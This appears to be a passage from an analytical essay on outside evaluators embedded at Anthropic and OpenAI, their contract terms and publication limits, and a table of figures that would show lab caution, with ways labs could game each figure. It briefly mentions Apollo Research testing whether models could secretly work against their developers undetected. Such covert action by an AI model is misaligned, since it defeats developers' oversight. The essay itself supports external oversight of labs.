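Anthropic also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, which is less independent. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses. Accenture would not meet that standard, so a favourable finding from it should count for less than one from METR.

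OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets only what its assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but plans to publish some of its findings.

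Under Apollo's terms, much of the evidence can still stay hidden. Its team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

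That last restriction matters because much of the evidence of racing is known to employees, such as why a launch date moved. Staff also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. If remaining staff believe the two, they may tell evaluators less, even if their contracts allow them to say more.

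The evaluators' assignments also leave gaps. At OpenAI they focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so nobody is assigned to compare a launch plan before and after a rival's release. METR has a broader remit at Anthropic and could make that comparison. It might not be able to publish every number, since Anthropic considers compute and training information commercially sensitive, but it could still report that safety's share of compute had fallen since its last visit. That would be far more useful than a company's own figure for a single week.

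Anthropic's arrangement with METR perhaps makes the odds that the company is cautious 1.5 times as high, because a racing lab would hesitate to let in critics it could not silence. OpenAI's narrower terms are weaker evidence of caution. Both arrangements are voluntary, and ending one soon after an unfavourable report would be considerably stronger evidence of racing than never having had an evaluator.

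### The figures outsiders still need

A lab could target any published figure and improve it without becoming more cautious, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The table therefore includes the easiest way to do this for each figure.

| Indicator | Exact figure wanted | Who holds it | Is it public? | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Planned launch date and planned tests, before and after a rival's launch | The lab's executives and product staff | Only through leaks or court cases | Set a late official date and meet it easily |
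| Testing before release | Days each outside evaluator had with the final version, limits on its queries, and any refused request for more time | The lab and the evaluator | Partly, in system cards and survey answers | Count days spent on an early checkpoint |
| Safety's share of compute | Compute for safety divided by all compute, every quarter, under a fixed definition | The lab's managers of computing power | One week for Anthropic; only a change for OpenAI | Count monitoring and security as safety, or choose a good week |
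| Safety's share of staff | Technical staff who work mainly on alignment, divided by all technical staff | The lab | Total headcount for Anthropic, but not the share | Rename product teams |
| Capability steps | Scores of the best internal and best public models on the same date and scale | The lab, and METR at Anthropic | Yes for released models; rarely for internal ones | Release small steps and use the large ones internally |
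| Refusals to ship | Date the model was ready, reason for holding it back, and sales the lab expected to lose | The lab's executives | Only when the lab announces a refusal | Hold back a model that costs too much to run |
| Keeping safety rules | Every occasion on which a rule applied, and what the lab did | The lab's safety staff and board | The rules are public; most occasions are not | Loosen the rule before it applies |
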